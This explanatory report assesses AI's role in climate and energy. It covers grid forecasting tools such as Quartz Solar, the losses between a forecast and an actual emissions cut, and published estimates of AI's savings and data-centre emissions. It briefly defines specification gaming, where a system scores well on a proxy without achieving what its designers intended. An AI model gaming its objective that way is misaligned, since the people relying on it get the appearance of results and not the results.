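# Using AI on climate and energy problems: what it can deliver, how its targets go wrong, and how fast to deploy it

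## What AI does in climate and energy work

In climate and energy work, artificial intelligence mostly means machine learning, which is software that learns from past data to predict, classify or recommend. Researchers were using it long before general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appeared. Climate scientist Jennifer Francis has worked with neural networks, a common kind of machine learning, for almost two decades, according to Woodwell Climate's *Robots on the rise?*.

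Many of these projects promise to lower greenhouse gas emissions, which are measured at world scale in gigatonnes, or billions of tonnes. The *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts energy-related carbon dioxide emissions at nearly 38.4 gigatonnes in 2025, a record. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 gigatonnes from fossil sources, 0.4% below its own figure for 2025. One gigatonne is about 2.6% of a year's emissions. Saving a million tonnes a year would be a great deal for one piece of software, but it would lower the total by less than 0.003%.

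### Five uses

Forecasting is the easiest use to document. A grid operator must match supply to demand at every moment, and passing cloud can quickly remove a lot of solar power. Most British panels feed local networks, where the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the country's grid, cannot see their output. Its control room therefore keeps other generators, typically fossil-fuelled, in reserve, as NESO's *Innovation in Action* (2026) explains. Quartz Solar, a tool from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, combines live satellite images with weather predictions to refine its estimate of solar output minute by minute. It went live in the control room in 2025, and Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) credits it with cutting about 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That figure is the developer's own estimate,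 and the announcement does not show how it was calculated. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* confirms that staff use the tool when they decide how much reserve to hold, and repeats the £30 million savings figure.

Weather services have also begun using AI. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office explains the method in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a set of interviews with ten specialists for the website Carbon Brief. A model learns from past weather to predict the next few hours, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next until it reaches about two weeks ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now issues such a forecast alongside its traditional one. Climate projection is harder because there are no observations of the future climate to train on. McNeall prefers using AI to imitate or speed up existing physical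 models, which keeps the physics that gives people confidence in them.

In equipment control, software sets or recommends how a furnace, a cooling plant or a fleet of power stations runs. Choosing which stations run, and how hard, is called dispatch. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports $20 million in savings from dispatch optimisation at two American power companies. Dispatch that lowers costs can still raise emissions. In 2025 higher gas prices encouraged American generators to switch from gas to coal, which added more than 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by the IEA's estimate. An optimiser set only to minimise fuel cost would have favoured the same switch.

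Researchers searching for new materials and technologies use AI to rank candidates. For example, they train a model on the known properties of battery materials, use it to score thousands of untested candidates, and make the most promising ones in a laboratory. The IEA considers many energy problems well suited to this approach because they involve complex designs, trade-offs between properties and rich datasets, and because new energy technologies often take decades to reach the market. Investment has so far been small, with companies that have an AI-related pitch receiving only 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups. This use of AI will also take the longest to affect emissions, because somebody must still manufacture the material and sell it in place of something dirtier.

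Emissions monitoring applies image recognition to data from satellites, aircraft and drones. Methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines, absorbs infrared light at known wavelengths, so a model can search images for a plume's signature. *4 ways AI can help with climate change*, from the American public radio station WFDD, includes methane detection among its examples. Detecting leaks reduces emissions only if someone repairs them. Scientists at Woodwell Climate use AI to map thawing Arctic tundra, where warming soil releases carbon that had been frozen. Other groups use it to estimate the carbon stored in individual trees.

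The newest use is planning and research by agents. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), which covers a meeting on agents in climate modelling, defines these roughly as general-purpose systems that can plan a task, write and run code, and revise their own results with limited human oversight. Early in 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini model as a "co-scientist" on a review of research into the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026) reports that the team synthesised 79 papers and revised the text 104 times in 46 person-hours, about ten times faster than usual. The AI wrote 42% of the final version, and the scientists found that it needed substantial oversight. Planners also use more specialised tools. The Texas grid operator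 ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for the studies that precede a new grid connection, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

### Narrow machine learning and frontier AI

Quartz Solar and Gemini are both called AI but have little else in common. Quartz Solar is narrow machine learning, which uses models trained for one task. Gemini is frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An argument about "AI and the climate" that treats the two kinds as the same will usually be wrong about energy use, and often about the evidence too.

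AI's energy use varies widely by task. The developers of Quartz Solar built two computers for their research, with six graphics processors between them, and rented some cloud machines, according to the project record hosted by the Energy Networks Association, which represents Britain's network companies. They estimated that a national forecast in fifty versions, to show the range of possible outcomes, would take around 25 minutes to run. AI weather models also need far less computing power than the physical models they compete with, McNeall told Tandon. For frontier AI, the IEA found in April 2026 that a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same period, but video generation, long reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more per query.

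The evidence for these uses differs just as much. A narrow forecasting tool can be checked against the weather every day, so it soon has a long record of scores. The Atlantic review is a single trial. Its tenfold gain in speed rests on a comparison with how long such reviews usually take, since no second team wrote the same review without AI, and the people who judged the text had helped to write it. The result may still be right, but a buyer has much less evidence for it. Results in this field also become outdated quickly. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) said that his own survey from two years earlier "might as well be prehistory".

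### From a model's output to a change in emissions

An AI model's output, such as a forecast, reduces emissions only if it changes a decision made by a person or an automatic controller, the decision changes something physical, and that physical change means less greenhouse gas enters the air. A wind forecast for the British grid shows how each step can fail.

An AI model's output may be wrong, or it may be accurate but not the quantity the user needs. Grid operators use regional wind forecasts to decide which power stations to have ready and how much reserve to hold, and forecast errors lead them to rely on fossil-fuelled plants that are already running. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on a Google DeepMind weather model of that name, tested the model on this problem by converting predicted wind speeds at 5,344 wind farm sites to power with a standard curve and adding up the results by region.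 The forecasts were more skilful, though the paper describes the experiment as simplified. Errors grow in the conversion because power rises with the cube of wind speed over much of a turbine's working range. A forecast that is 10% too high on speed is therefore about 33% too high on power (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). Turbines shut down altogether in storms, and AI models are also weak at forecasting storms. According to an April 2026 headline in Carbon Brief's *Climate modelling* archive, traditional models still outperform AI on extreme weather.

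Even an excellent forecast changes nothing if the control room, out of caution or habit, holds the same reserve as before. Control rooms do depart from a simple ranking of units by price. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) gives a combined "skip rate" of 30% for March 2026, which is broadly how often staff passed over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one. The figure does not measure whether staff trust forecasts, but it is a reason not to assume that better forecasts lead to better instructions to power stations.

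Britain's most visible losses now occur in the physical link. Engineers built much of the grid around large fossil-fuel stations between the 1950s and the 1970s, according to Britain's National Audit Office (NAO). When the lines out of windy regions fill up, NESO pays wind farms to switch off, which the industry calls curtailment, and pays other plants nearer the cities to replace them. In March 2026 it curtailed about 1.5 terawatt-hours of wind (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Wind farms delivered 7.1 terawatt-hours that month, so roughly a sixth of what they could have produced went unused. The IET's *Record wasted wind power in 2025* reports just over 10 terawatt-hours of curtailed renewable power in Great Britain that year, up 22% from 2024. Young's *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (2026) puts the bill for 2026 at £1.51 billion by early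 October, of which £1.28 billion went to gas plants.

In an extreme case in the last week of November 2026, NESO warned on four consecutive days that it might not have enough power, while it was paying Scottish wind farms to stop generating. *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days* (Watts, 2026) showed that every warning excluded more generation because of grid constraints than the shortfall it announced. On the Thursday, the shortfall was 2.79 gigawatts and the excluded generation was almost 6 gigawatts. Watts wrote that Britain "was short of wires", and even a perfect wind forecast would not have brought any more of that power south. Software that gets more out of existing lines might have helped move some of it, and the IEA counts AI among the tools for doing this, but that is a different product from forecasting and its effects need to be checked separately.

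Better forecasting reduces carbon dioxide emissions if it lets a gas plant stand down, but hardly reduces them if it displaces a hydroelectric station or a battery that had charged on wind power. A gas plant may also keep running for reasons unrelated to wind. In March, NESO had to bring on more units to keep voltage within limits.

The losses between a better forecast and lower emissions multiply. Suppose, using invented but reasonable figures, that a better forecast would allow 100 megawatt-hours less gas-fired generation, at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, for a potential saving of 40 tonnes. If the control room acts on the forecast half the time, and the grid can deliver the replacement power in 80% of those cases, the saving is 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 16 tonnes. Anyone who converts forecast accuracy directly into tonnes is assuming that both rates are 100%.

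### Objective, proxy, baseline and the rest

A system's objective is the quantity that people build it or tell it to maximise or minimise. For a solar forecast, this is usually a measure of error, such as the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between forecast and actual output, regardless of direction. Low forecast error is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the result people want, which here is a cheaper and cleaner grid. Proxies are unavoidable, and a system can score well on one without achieving what its designers intended, a failure known as specification gaming.

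A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system. The reported improvement from Quartz Solar, a forecasting tool, varies with the baseline and with how far ahead it forecasts. According to the announcement, the tool is 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's earlier ones, with an average error of 233 megawatts against 650 for the existing forecast. NESO gives that ratio for forecasts up to two hours ahead. For forecasts from zero to eight hours ahead, the Energy Networks Association's project record lists the tool as about 40% more accurate than two other forecasts in use. Both claims can be true, but the smaller one is more relevant to a buyer who plans reserves six hours ahead.

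Baselines for emissions are even harder to set because the weather changes from year to year. Emissions in advanced economies rose 0.5% in 2025, but the IEA calculates that they would have fallen by about 0.5% without weather effects. A utility that installed new software in January 2025 and compared its emissions with the previous year's could have got the direction of the software's effect wrong.

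Avoided emissions are greenhouse gases that would have been released in the baseline but weren't, because somebody used the system. They can't be measured directly because the baseline never happened. Figures for clean technology in general are also estimates for this reason. The IEA estimates that the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps deployed since 2019 avoided around 3 gigatonnes of emissions in 2025. The 300,000 tonnes claimed for Quartz Solar are about one ten-thousandth of that.

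Rebound is extra consumption that results from an efficiency gain and cancels some or all of the saving. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars. Software may drive a car more efficiently, but if the comfort draws passengers away from buses and trains, total energy use can still rise.

### Two speeds

Discussions of AI in climate and energy work involve two rates of change that are easy to confuse. One is how fast people adopt climate tools. The other is how fast companies build AI itself and the data centres that house it, which need more and more electricity.

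AI tools for climate and energy are slow to reach full use. Open Climate Fix delivered a first operational version of its solar forecast to the British electricity control room in December 2022. In November 2025, nearly three years later, it announced that the finished tool was live. Data took longer to clean than planned, security was harder than expected, and NESO's forecasting team had high staff turnover, all common problems in software projects at large organisations. The obstacles elsewhere are similar. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their largest barrier to using AI, and policies that open electricity data to outsiders cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

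AI infrastructure is growing quickly by comparison. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in the 18 months to April 2026. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025.

In *Artificial intelligence and climate change*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Polizzi (2026) weighs AI's help with efficiency, innovation and forecasting against the electricity it consumes. Both effects are real, but different people control them. A grid operator can adopt a solar forecast next month without anyone training a larger general-purpose model, and a technology company can double its data centres without any energy firm changing what it does. The two are hardest to separate for agents, because a better research assistant may well require a better frontier model. Forecasting on the scale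 of Quartz Solar is limited instead by the need for clean data, trained staff and control-room operators willing to act on the forecasts.

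## Estimating how much AI could cut emissions

Published estimates of how much AI as a whole could cut emissions are thousands of times larger than the 300,000 tonnes a year claimed for Quartz Solar. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates savings of 3.2 to 5.4 gigatonnes a year by 2035, while the IEA estimates 1.4. These totals are based on assumptions about how much AI could improve selected sectors of the economy and how many people would adopt the improvements, rather than on adding up the savings from tools already in use.

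These totals are estimates of potential, meaning what would happen if certain conditions held. A forecast also has to account for how likely those conditions are. If a technology would save one gigatonne if everyone used it, but only a fifth of the market is likely to, the potential is one gigatonne and the forecast is 0.2 gigatonnes. The best-known studies estimate only the potential, so anyone setting a climate target still needs a forecast.

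The early estimates came from companies that sell AI. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC suggested in 2019 that AI could cut global emissions by 1.5% to 4% by 2030. Google and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) later gave a figure of 5% to 10%. Stern and colleagues object that neither study was peer reviewed or disclosed its full method. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), a report from the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi traces the 5% to 10% figure to a 2021 blog post in which BCG extrapolated from its "experience with clients". Google still used the figure in an April 2025 policy roadmap for the European Union.

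### How Stern and colleagues reach their total

Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, and colleagues there and at the consultancy Systemiq estimated how much AI could cut emissions from only three sectors, which were electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. Together these emitted 27.2 gigatonnes in 2023, nearly half the world total.

Their model starts from the S-curve that new technologies tend to follow, in which sales grow slowly while a product serves a niche, quickly once ordinary buyers take it up, and slowly again as the market fills. The team drew a curve for each sector from the history of similar technologies. To place a technology on its curve, they rated its affordability (cost relative to the alternatives), attractiveness (performance and convenience) and accessibility (how easily people can get it and use it). Each rating has five levels,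 from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2). The three ratings can combine in 125 ways, and each combination corresponds to one rate of adoption.

Affordability, attractiveness and accessibility have different weights. The researchers scored the state of each market in 2023 and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find a set of candidate weightings, none of which was better than the others on every criterion. For each sector, they chose the weighting that favoured the condition experts considered most important, which for power was affordability.

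They then rated each technology for 2035, once under business as usual, in which governments keep the climate pledges they have already announced, and once assuming AI has helped. AI's contribution is the difference between the two resulting adoption rates.

An invented example shows how much one rating can change the estimated market share. Affordability, attractiveness and accessibility have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a meat substitute is rated −1, −1 and 0 on them, for a weighted score of −0.8. On an S-curve with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (score − 0.2))), that score corresponds to 12% of the market. If AI improves attractiveness by one level, the share rises to 20%, and with two levels it rises to 31%. Historical data can help set the curve's shape but can't show how far AI will move a product along it by 2035, so the paper's estimate of that is a judgment.

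The model also includes gains from using AI to get more out of clean technology after people have bought it. Solar panels and wind turbines deliver more electricity, and cars carry more passengers per trip. These gains make up nearly all of AI's effect in the power sector, because solar and wind are already cheap and attractive enough that AI hardly changes how fast they spread.

| Sector | What AI is assumed to change by 2035 | Low (Gt a year) | High (Gt a year) | Share of high total |
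|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 20% more output from the same solar and wind capacity | 1.8 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–33% of the market, or 27–50% in a "highly ambitious" case, instead of 8–14% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 56% |
| Light road vehicles | More shared trips, and electric car adoption 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Total | | 3.2 | 5.4 | 100% |

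More than half of the upper figure therefore depends on what people eat. Alternative proteins are substitutes for meat and dairy, such as those made from plants. Stern and colleagues expect AI to find proteins with better taste and texture and to nudge shoppers towards them. In the highly ambitious scenario, AI also lowers production costs until the substitutes cost the same as conventional products in every category. Meat and dairy account for 2.1 of the 2.2 gigatonnes between the low total, which uses the bottom of the ordinary AI scenario, and the high total, which uses the top of the highly ambitious one.

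The published savings for food roughly equal the gain in market share multiplied by the sector's 8.7 gigatonnes of emissions in 2023. A rise from 8% to 18% gives 0.9 gigatonnes, as reported, and a rise from 14% to 50% gives 3.1, compared with a reported 3.0. By this calculation, each percentage point of market share gained saves about 87 million tonnes, nearly 300 times the saving claimed for Quartz Solar.

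The arithmetic is sound, but the market shares are very ambitious. Romani (2025) wrote in *What is AI's role in the climate transition*, an earlier summary of the same analysis, that AI "could replace up to 50% of meat and dairy consumption". The scientific part is plausible, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has already predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. But software can do only a small part of the work. Food companies would have to turn promising proteins into products, build factories and match the price of milk and chicken, and shoppers would have to replace up to half of their meat and dairy, all within nine years.

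The car estimate is smaller and raises similar doubts. In it, shared travel saves 0.4 gigatonnes by reducing the total distance driven. Faster adoption of electric cars saves another 0.2, because AI helps chemists find cheaper batteries and planners choose charger sites. To contribute to that saving, a battery material that a model proposes today still has to pass through laboratories, factories and car design before 2035.

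### Where the 20% comes from

Both the low and the high total include the 1.8 gigatonnes for power, so the quality of that estimate matters more than its share of the high total suggests. It assumes that AI could raise the load factor of solar and wind by up to 20%. Load factor is the electricity a plant delivers divided by what it would deliver running at full power all the time. A 20% increase would raise a wind farm's load factor from 30% to 36%.

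For this increase, Stern and colleagues cite "Paper on WIND POWER Efficiency from AI", with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, an American government laboratory, as author and 2023 as the date. This describes a paper but doesn't identify a specific publication. *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Wind Plant Optimization for Nationwide Evaluation of Land Use* (2024), from the same laboratory, is on a similar subject but may not be the work they meant. It covers land use and revenue, with gains of up to $3.7 million a year for individual plants and negligible gains in some settings.

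A better documented 20% figure elsewhere in their article refers to monetary value. Google's *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy* describes a DeepMind system that predicted the output of Google's wind farms 36 hours ahead and recommended how much power to commit to supplying the grid each hour of the next day. Electricity delivered on schedule is often worth more, and Google estimated that the system raised the value of its wind energy by roughly 20% compared with making no time-based commitments.

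The value of electricity can rise without any increase in output. If a wind farm sells 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each, it earns $3,000. If a promise to deliver on schedule raises the price to $36, it earns $3,600 for the same amount of electricity. Emissions might still fall if the grid operator then held less reserve, but the size of that fall can't be calculated from the revenue. Stern and colleagues correctly describe DeepMind's result as a gain in economic value, so there is no proof that they confused value with output. But readers cannot confirm from the reference cited for the load factor that the other 20% measures output.

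Engineering evidence suggests that 20% is too high as a worldwide average. Wake steering increases a wind farm's output by turning the front turbines slightly so that their turbulent air misses the ones behind. *The value of wake steering wind farm flow control* modelled this at 15 American wind plants and found increases of 0.4% to 1.7% in annual output. Reducing curtailment could add much more in some places. Recovering everything that NESO curtailed in March 2026 would have raised British wind output by 21%, though that was a single month on a grid with too few power lines.

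The step from extra output to avoided emissions is better supported. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings* reports an IEA estimate that a 1% increase in the use of renewables would save 120 million tonnes by 2035. At that rate a 20% increase would save 2.4 gigatonnes, so 1.8 gigatonnes is moderate for an increase that large. If the increase is 1.7% instead of 20%, the saving in the power sector drops to about 0.2 gigatonnes, and the total for all three sectors becomes 1.6 to 3.8 gigatonnes.

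This matters for the article's main conclusion, that AI's savings would more than offset its own emissions. Stern and colleagues put those emissions at 0.4 to 1.6 gigatonnes a year in 2035. Their lowest estimate of the savings, 3.2 gigatonnes, is double the highest estimate of emissions. With the smaller gain in the power sector, the two are equal. The conclusion no longer holds by a wide margin, but it could well be right, because the IEA's later projections for data centres are below the middle of the three scenarios behind the emissions range.

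The total may also be too low. It leaves out heavy industry and buildings, as well as the way progress in one sector can speed up another. Romani called the estimates "likely substantial underestimates" for these two reasons. The total also covers only AI as it stood when the estimates were made, and models have improved a great deal since. But it excludes rebound and the use of AI in emission-intensive activities too, which could make it too high. Adding the missing sectors would not make the assumption about wind and solar any safer.

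The paper does not claim that its estimated total reduction will happen by itself. In LSE's announcement of the research, Stern said that the commercial incentives to use AI for such purposes may be weak without active public policy.

### The IEA's estimates

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) models a narrower scenario, the Widespread Adoption Case, in which whole sectors take up AI applications that already exist. The IEA took savings from real-world case studies, assumed a level of deployment in each sector, and estimated that adoption would avoid 1.4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035.

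Road freight shows how such a calculation works. The IEA says better routes and driving can save 5% to 10% of fuel, and it assumes 50% to 70% of road freight fleets adopt the software, depending on the country. Multiplying the two ranges gives a saving of 2.5% to 7% across all fleets. The IEA assumes savings of 2% to 6% in energy-intensive industry and allows for more than 10% in high-technology manufacturing, where more of the equipment is already digital. Two-thirds of the saving in industry comes from using less electricity, so the emissions avoided depend on how clean the grid is at the time.

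Estimates based on case studies may be too high, because companies tend to publish their successes and the first sites to install a new system are often the ones best suited to it. The IEA partly corrects for this by assuming less deployment and smaller savings where plants and buildings have few sensors.

The 1.4-gigatonne result appears as two different percentages. The chapter on emissions gives it as around 4% of energy sector emissions, while Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the report's figure of "around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035". It equals 3.6% of the 38.4 gigatonnes that the world's energy use emitted in 2025.

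The IEA says that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure the wide adoption needed to reach this potential, and that AI's combined effect on emissions could be marginal even in 2035. It also calculates that AI would cut enough emissions to match those of all data centres in its central projection if it reached about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-technology industry and 15% of other light industry. These thresholds are more useful than the total because policymakers and researchers can check progress against them.

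The IEA and Stern and colleagues both find that AI could save more than it emits, but they mostly count different savings, so the IEA's estimate gives little independent support to theirs. The IEA's 1.4 gigatonnes come from industry, transport and buildings, and include nothing for food or for extra output from wind and solar farms. Stern and colleagues include nothing for factories, buildings, lorries or aircraft. The two estimates overlap mainly on cars. The IEA also counts only carbon dioxide, whereas Stern and colleagues include other greenhouse gases, which matter a great deal for cattle. The IEA's figure therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 3.0 gigatonnes from alternative proteins.

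A year later, the IEA estimated energy savings instead of emissions cuts. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) estimate that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules by 2035 if whole sectors adopted them (an exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours). That is roughly what Indonesia uses in a year, or 3% of the 450 exajoules that the world's final consumers use today. Industry accounts for 8 of the 13.5 exajoules.

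Converting the figure to tonnes requires an assumption about which fuels people stop burning. At today's world average of 38.4 gigatonnes for 450 exajoules, the saving would be a little under 1.2 gigatonnes. This is close to the 2025 estimate, as expected, because the IEA used the same approach.

Spencer and Singh also explain why adoption is slow. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart, and little more than a quarter of cars have a data connection. Financial incentives are another obstacle. Many regulators let utilities earn a set return on capital spending, so a utility can profit more from building a new line than from buying software that makes the line unnecessary. Better AI models would not change that rule. Spencer and Singh write that most successes so far have been individual case studies, and they warn readers to keep the potential in perspective.

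### Joshi's audit of 154 claims

Joshi examined the evidence behind such claims. He selected eight of the reports, papers and corporate publications that the media cite most often, including documents from the IEA, Google and Microsoft. In September and October 2025 he searched them for every statement that an AI technology would bring a material net cut in emissions, and found 154. He recorded the type of AI and the type of evidence for each, and published the full spreadsheet.

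Of the claims, 26% cited published academic research, 29% relied on corporate publications, and 8% on the media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers. The other 36% cited nothing. Some of the references were very weak. The IEA's 2025 report says that AI tools can avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction. Joshi traced that figure to a cost-estimating company's website, which offered no primary evidence for it. A claim that AI cut fuel use by 5% across the Carnival cruise fleet traced back to a maritime website with no named authors.

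His most instructive example comes from Google's 2025 environmental report, which describes a tool that uses image recognition to map rooftops suitable for solar panels. The report says the tool would "help enable partners" to cut 6 million tonnes of emissions, compared with about 1,000 tonnes emitted by running the service. Joshi read the footnotes and found that the 6 million tonnes were the full savings from the solar panels. Against a proper baseline, only panels installed because of the tool would count. If those were 5% of the installations, for example, the saving would be 300,000 tonnes, still far more than the service emits.

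Joshi also found that 150 of the 154 claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, which includes some narrow uses of generative models. The other four involved consumer chatbots and similar tools, and all came from a 2023 Microsoft publication. One of them was that GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is not an emissions saving. He found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions. He concludes that technology companies use the benefits of one kind of AI to excuse the energy use of another.

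Spencer and Singh support part of that argument. They find that many commercial products in the energy sector still use older methods that need less energy. But they also describe links that Joshi's division leaves out. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has improved predictions of how materials will behave, and researchers and grid operators are starting to use language models in their daily work. A buyer can easily separate the electricity bill of a solar forecast from that of a chatbot, but it is harder to separate the research that led to them.

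A claim that the audit lists as uncited may still be true. The figure for Quartz Solar, for instance, may be right even without a published calculation. Citing published research also doesn't guarantee that a claim is well supported. A company that cited Stern and colleagues for a 20% rise in output would fall within Joshi's best-supported 26% of claims, although their own reference for that number doesn't lead to a source. The audit also counts every claim equally, whether it involves a thousand tonnes or a billion, so its percentages are shares of claims, not of emissions.

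Publicity for the audit went further than its findings. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) called 74% of the claims "unproven", a figure that covers every claim outside the 26%. Joshi writes that the results do not suggest AI will have no climate benefits, and that many of the examples include measured reductions. The audit also misstates Stern and colleagues' estimate as a 36% cut in global emissions. They wrote that AI could move the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path by 2035.

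Campaign groups including the Green Web Foundation, Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth commissioned and paid for the work (Green Web Foundation, 2026). That is a reason to check the coding, which readers can do in the public spreadsheet. The same caution applies to research with ties to AI companies. Google and Microsoft contributed to the IEA's 2025 report, and Stern and colleagues thank the head of Google DeepMind for his feedback. Stern and colleagues keep their underlying data at Systemiq and share it only on request.

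### A checklist for reading an estimate

1. Find the adoption rate that the estimate assumes and compare it with today's. If the authors give no rate, treat the figure as a ceiling.
2. Split the total into its parts. Remove the largest and see whether the conclusion still holds.
3. Follow the reference for the most important input back to the original measurement, and check its unit. Money, forecast accuracy and electricity are not interchangeable.
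4. Check the baseline. Solar panels that people would have bought anyway belong in it.
5. Check that the AI behind the saving is the kind you are being asked to buy or approve.
6. See whether the authors subtracted AI's own emissions, rebound and enabled emissions. If they did not, the figure is a gross saving.
7. Put a measured value in place of the boldest assumption and work out the total again.

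## Counting the emissions AI adds

The savings estimates from Stern and colleagues and from the IEA are gross figures, which don't subtract the emissions AI adds. Data centres use electricity, AI helps oil and gas companies produce more fuel, and consumption rises when AI makes goods cheaper or people richer. Researchers know the emissions from data centres to within about a factor of two. The other two sources may be several times larger, but nobody has measured either, and the published figures for them come from economic models.

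### Data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world total and 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. In its central case, the IEA projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. It expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which would be about 2% of power-sector emissions that year and is equal to 0.9% of all energy-related emissions in 2025.

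Nobody meters all of the world's data centres, so Spencer and Singh count machines instead. They use manufacturers' shipments to estimate how many servers are running, and then work out how much power each one draws. An idle server still uses some electricity, and the rest depends on how busy it is:

power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Suppose a server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load. At 60% utilisation it draws 2 + 0.6 × 8, or 6.8 kilowatts. Cooling and power supply add to this, so the IEA multiplies the server's draw by power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity reaching the computers. The world average was 1.38 in 2025, which brings the total for this server to about 9.4 kilowatts. Across the whole industry, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours, including 352 for computing equipment.

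The method works best for projections a few years ahead, because a new chip factory takes about two years to open and analysts can estimate how many servers the existing ones will supply. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need limits production to about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Long waits for transformers and grid connections also slow growth. After 2030 these limits loosen and the projections diverge. The IEA's April 2026 figures for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 terawatt-hours across four cases, with 1,193 in the central case. The agency has since published a new World Energy Outlook, in which it highlights the "profound uncertainty" that the Hormuz crisis has created (Evans 2026, *IEA*, Carbon Brief).

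The hardest thing to predict is what people will ask AI to do. Energy use per task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. Google reported a 33-fold drop in the year to May 2025 and estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours. Spencer and Singh assume a generous 1 watt-hour per query and 10 billion queries a day, which is about the number of internet searches worldwide. That comes to 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the energy data centres use.

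Spencer and Singh also give rough figures for the electricity used by graphics processors alone, from 0.05 watt-hours for text from a medium-sized model to 50 for an agent that reasons through several steps. A billion such tasks a day, a tenth of the number of queries above, would use about 18 terawatt-hours a year, five times as much as all those queries. Agents can also keep running while nobody is waiting for an answer, so people's screen time does not limit demand. Companies that publish energy figures per prompt have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work. Until they do, readers can infer little about total demand from a low figure per prompt.

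Converting electricity use into emissions requires another assumption, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. The IEA's figures for 2035 imply an average of about 0.29 tonnes per megawatt-hour across clean and dirty power stations. Estimating what a new data centre adds requires the marginal emissions rate, meaning the emissions caused by using one more unit of electricity at a given place and time. Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang (2026), in *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers*, modelled the American grid region by region and predict that existing gas plants will run harder to meet most of the new demand. The IEA expects American data centres to use about 200 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. That would add about 59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.29 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or about 81 million at the 0.4 tonnes typical of a gas plant.

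Some developers are building their own gas plants. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. *AI’s climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) describes a deal between Microsoft and Chevron for a large gas plant in Texas to supply data centres. Technology companies also buy renewable power under contracts that cover almost half of what data centres consume. Such a contract cuts emissions only if it leads to a plant that would not otherwise be built. In an example from MIT Sloan's press release *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), a technology firm claimed that its new data centre would run entirely on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not grow, so other customers had to draw more from a grid on which coal and gas supply nearly 60% of the power.

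Estimates differ even for the present. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* puts 2026 electricity use at 810 terawatt-hours and emissions at 0.4 gigatonnes in En-ROADS, the climate simulator that the non-profit developed with the MIT Sloan School of Management. Those emissions are already higher than the IEA projects for 2035. The guide also quotes the IEA's figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 but does not reconcile it with its own. A year's growth of 17% would raise the IEA figure to only 567 terawatt-hours.

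Both figures include computing other than AI. AI-focused data centres used roughly a third of the electricity in 2025 and will use about half in 2030, while the rest serves websites, payments, storage and other ordinary computing. Attributing all 350 million tonnes to AI would overstate its emissions. But the IEA's electricity count leaves out the energy used to make chips and construct buildings. Climate Interactive says operations account for over 80% of a data centre's lifetime energy use, so including the rest would raise the energy total by less than a quarter.

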